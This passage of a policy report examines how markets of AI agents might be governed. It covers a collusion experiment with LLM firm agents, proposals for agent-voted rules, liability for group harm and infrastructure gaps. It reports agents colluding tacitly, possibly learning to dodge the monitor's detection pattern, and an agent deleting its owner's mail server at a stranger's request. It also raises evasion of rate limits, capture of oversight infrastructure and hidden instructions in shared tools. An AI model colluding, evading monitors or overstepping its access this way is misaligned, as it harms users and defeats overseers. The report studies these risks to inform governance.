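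In a companion experiment, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on two simulated firms, each run by an agent. In every round, the firms decided how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. They could collude without exchanging messages if each left one good mostly to the other. The experiment compared a market without rules, a market in which the agents' prompts forbade collusion, and a market with a governance graph. Fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit. Each version had 90 runs, each given a collusion score from 0 to 4 based on how far the firms departed from ordinary competition.

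| Result | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three matching pairs and three mixed ones. The governance graph lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect, and with two GPT-5 Mini agents the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the fines did not prevent all misconduct.

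The Oracle looked for some of the same signs of market division that determined the collusion score, so the agents may have learned to avoid the pattern that led to fines without competing much harder. Profit was 16% lower than in the market without rules, which suggests that competition increased, but the fines account for some of that fall. The experiment also had only two firms and one well-understood kind of misconduct. A list of fines would have covered the crash of 3,000 tills only if someone had foreseen the accident or written a broader rule against running code on other people's computers.

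The developers have not published the training compute of these three models, so some or all may be above the EU threshold. Fines should work on a smaller model only if it can connect a penalty with its earlier actions. The experiment did not test whether smaller models can do this. However, a weaker agent might also be worse at finding a way to collude.

Pierucci and colleagues claim that their approach scales better than checking how agents interact. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, while an overseer can check one governance graph and then track each agent's standing. This comparison probably understates the overseer's work, because the overseer also has to confirm that the penalties exceed any gain from misconduct. That gain may grow as agents with new abilities join, and the overseer would then have to check the graph again, even if nobody had changed it.

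### Agents that write their own rules

In the governance graph, designers write the rules. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) instead proposes dividing authority among separate branches, so that no single agent plans its work, carries it out and judges the result. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives a detailed design in which agents propose and vote on rules for each job, ordinary software enforces them, and a panel of humans settles disputes. The rules are smart contracts, programs stored on a public blockchain, so anyone can read them. Every agent has a human owner, who pays when the panel imposes a penalty.

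Before a job's rules take effect, an automatic review checks the budget, the required abilities, the separation of powers and the order of the tasks. The survey of payment software could pass all four checks. Later checks look for unusual behaviour and block forbidden outputs, but they would stop the fourth agent only if its actions looked abnormal or broke a rule people had already written.

Voting creates another difficulty because each agent has one vote and an owner can have many agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. That is nearly 90 agents per owner. Ruan and Zhang would require a deposit for each agent and look for groups that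 rank proposals suspiciously alike. They accept that small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may go undetected.

Ruan and Zhang have no results yet to compare with those from the governance graph. They planned 40 runs with 200 agents each, under four levels of governance, and a second experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents. In April 2026 the runs were still in progress, and only small pilot studies had finished. They planned to use a frontier model, so the results may not carry over to models below the threshold. A fixed program plays the human judges, so the experiment cannot show whether real people would judge quickly or fairly. Both researchers work at the NetX Foundation, and Ruan's proposal relies on NetX's blockchain and token, so they have an interest in its adoption.

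### Who pays for harm caused by a group

The proposals above assume that somebody can trace harm to an owner and make the owner pay. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that an AI agent, its developer and its user may all escape responsibility, because the law does not treat the agent as a person and neither the developer nor the user could predict what it would do. When many agents contribute to one result, even a complete record may not show who was at fault.

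*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a single agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request. Responsibility might lie with the person who asked, the owner who had not restricted access, or the organisation that deployed the agent. *Operational Agency* (2026) concludes that when an agent has absorbed strategies from thousands of others on a shared platform, its harmful conduct may not be traceable to any one person's choices.

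Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies that make tools for agents often don't count as providers of either models or systems under the EU's AI Act. If the crash program had come from a public tool library instead of the third agent, its maker might have had no duties under the Act.

Better records would help in some cases. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests specifying each agent's promises in detail beforehand, so that investigators can find where its behaviour departed from them. It also notes that tracing responsibility through a large network may not lead to a single logical endpoint. The four agents could each have kept their promises to find a fault, reproduce it and count the shops affected, in which case investigators would find no departure.

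Tomašev and colleagues think lawmakers could create rules for groups of agents similar to those that corporate law applies to companies. When a company causes harm, a court can hold it liable without deciding which employee was most to blame.

The comparison is helpful, but a company is easy to sue because it has a registered name, property and directors, and it still exists after the people who caused the harm have left. Our four agents have no shared name or bank account, and they may have worked together for only ten minutes. To hold the group liable, a court would have to define it as a legal entity after the accident.

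One substitute is to make the owners jointly liable, so that the shops can recover the full $600,000 from any of them. Many legal systems do this when several wrongdoers cause one harm, but the shops would usually still have to show that the owner they sued did something wrong. Removing that requirement would make it more likely that victims are compensated, and it might discourage people from letting their agents accept small jobs from strangers.

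Another substitute is to set money aside before anything goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents post a bond before high-risk work and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Four bonds of $5,000 would cover only about 3% of the damage. Covering all of it would take $150,000 from each owner, which would exclude most small owners. A compensation fund spreads the cost more widely. If the market handled 10 million jobs a year, a ten-cent charge on each would raise $1 million, and the fund could pay the shops without anyone having to prove fault.

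A flat charge gives owners no reason to be careful, so Tomašev and colleagues favour insurance premiums that reflect each agent's role and risk. In the invented case, however, the danger came from combining the four agents, so an insurer that assessed them one by one could have charged a low premium for each.

The market's operator may be the closest replacement for the corporation. The operator is a legal entity, collects fees, keeps the records and can halt the agents, so making it liable would give it a reason to use those powers. This works only if there is an operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents that keep running after their owners die, or whose owners hide behind shell companies. It suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable. To compensate anyone, such an agent would need money that a court could seize.

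### The parts that already exist

Most of this framework is still a design. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not fully developed, and Reid and colleagues found large gaps in the infrastructure for agents on the open internet.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Technical standards for digital credentials; card payments that identify an agent as the buyer | A widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents |
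| Reputation | Early registries of agents | A system that resists fake identities and inflated praise |
| Automatic halts | Limits that a company sets on its own agents | A halt that works across platforms |
| Monitoring for collective ability | Maps of interactions in simulations and test environments | An observer who can see the whole open network |

Payments are among the most advanced parts of these proposals. In January 2026, Mastercard introduced a service in Australia that lets shops and banks recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, makes a purchase. The service identifies the agent that pays, but not other agents that helped choose the product.

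### Staying outside, undercutting and capture

Owners may stay outside a supervised market. Reid and colleagues note that nobody can compel the owners of self-hosted agents to adopt a shared identity. They point to Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that gives websites security certificates and became nearly universal. A similar service might attract honest owners, but those who want to hide would have no reason to use it.

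Tomašev and colleagues would allow only certified agents to request high-stakes actions, and want international coordination to prevent safe havens. If banks and cloud companies refused to deal with uncertified agents, operating without certification would become harder. Certification would not protect the 3,000 shops if their payment software accepted connections from anyone.

Safe agents may also lose customers to cheaper ones. Safety checks take time and computation, and customers who cannot judge their value will often choose the lower price. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful owners charge more, but admit that the costs and risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance. Ruan proposes building the checks into infrastructure that every participant has to use, so nobody saves money by skipping them. This solves the problem inside the market,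 but it also gives owners who dislike the cost another reason to leave the market.

Fixed limits are easy to evade, as the agent that contacted 400 shops a minute showed. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them, as financial auditors do. This conflicts with the governance graph of Pierucci and colleagues, in which the rules are public so that agents can predict the penalties and outsiders can check the enforcers. A market operator could publish the offences and fines but keep some detection methods secret. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether the operator applied the rules equally.

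Whoever controls the directory, the logs and the power to halt agents controls the market. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture this infrastructure and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons. They call for ways to hold whoever governs the market accountable but do not specify any.

Ruan and Zhang are more concrete. They would require at least five human judges, rotate them and exclude anyone linked to an agent involved in a case. But they assume they can trust the agents that register owners and turn agreed rules into code, and they acknowledge that their design offers no defence if both the judges and most of the other agents are compromised.

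Agents could also gain control gradually by supplying the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of public tools for agents with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Most of those tools may be harmless, but a market that checks only the agents would miss a fault or hidden instruction in a tool that thousands of them share.
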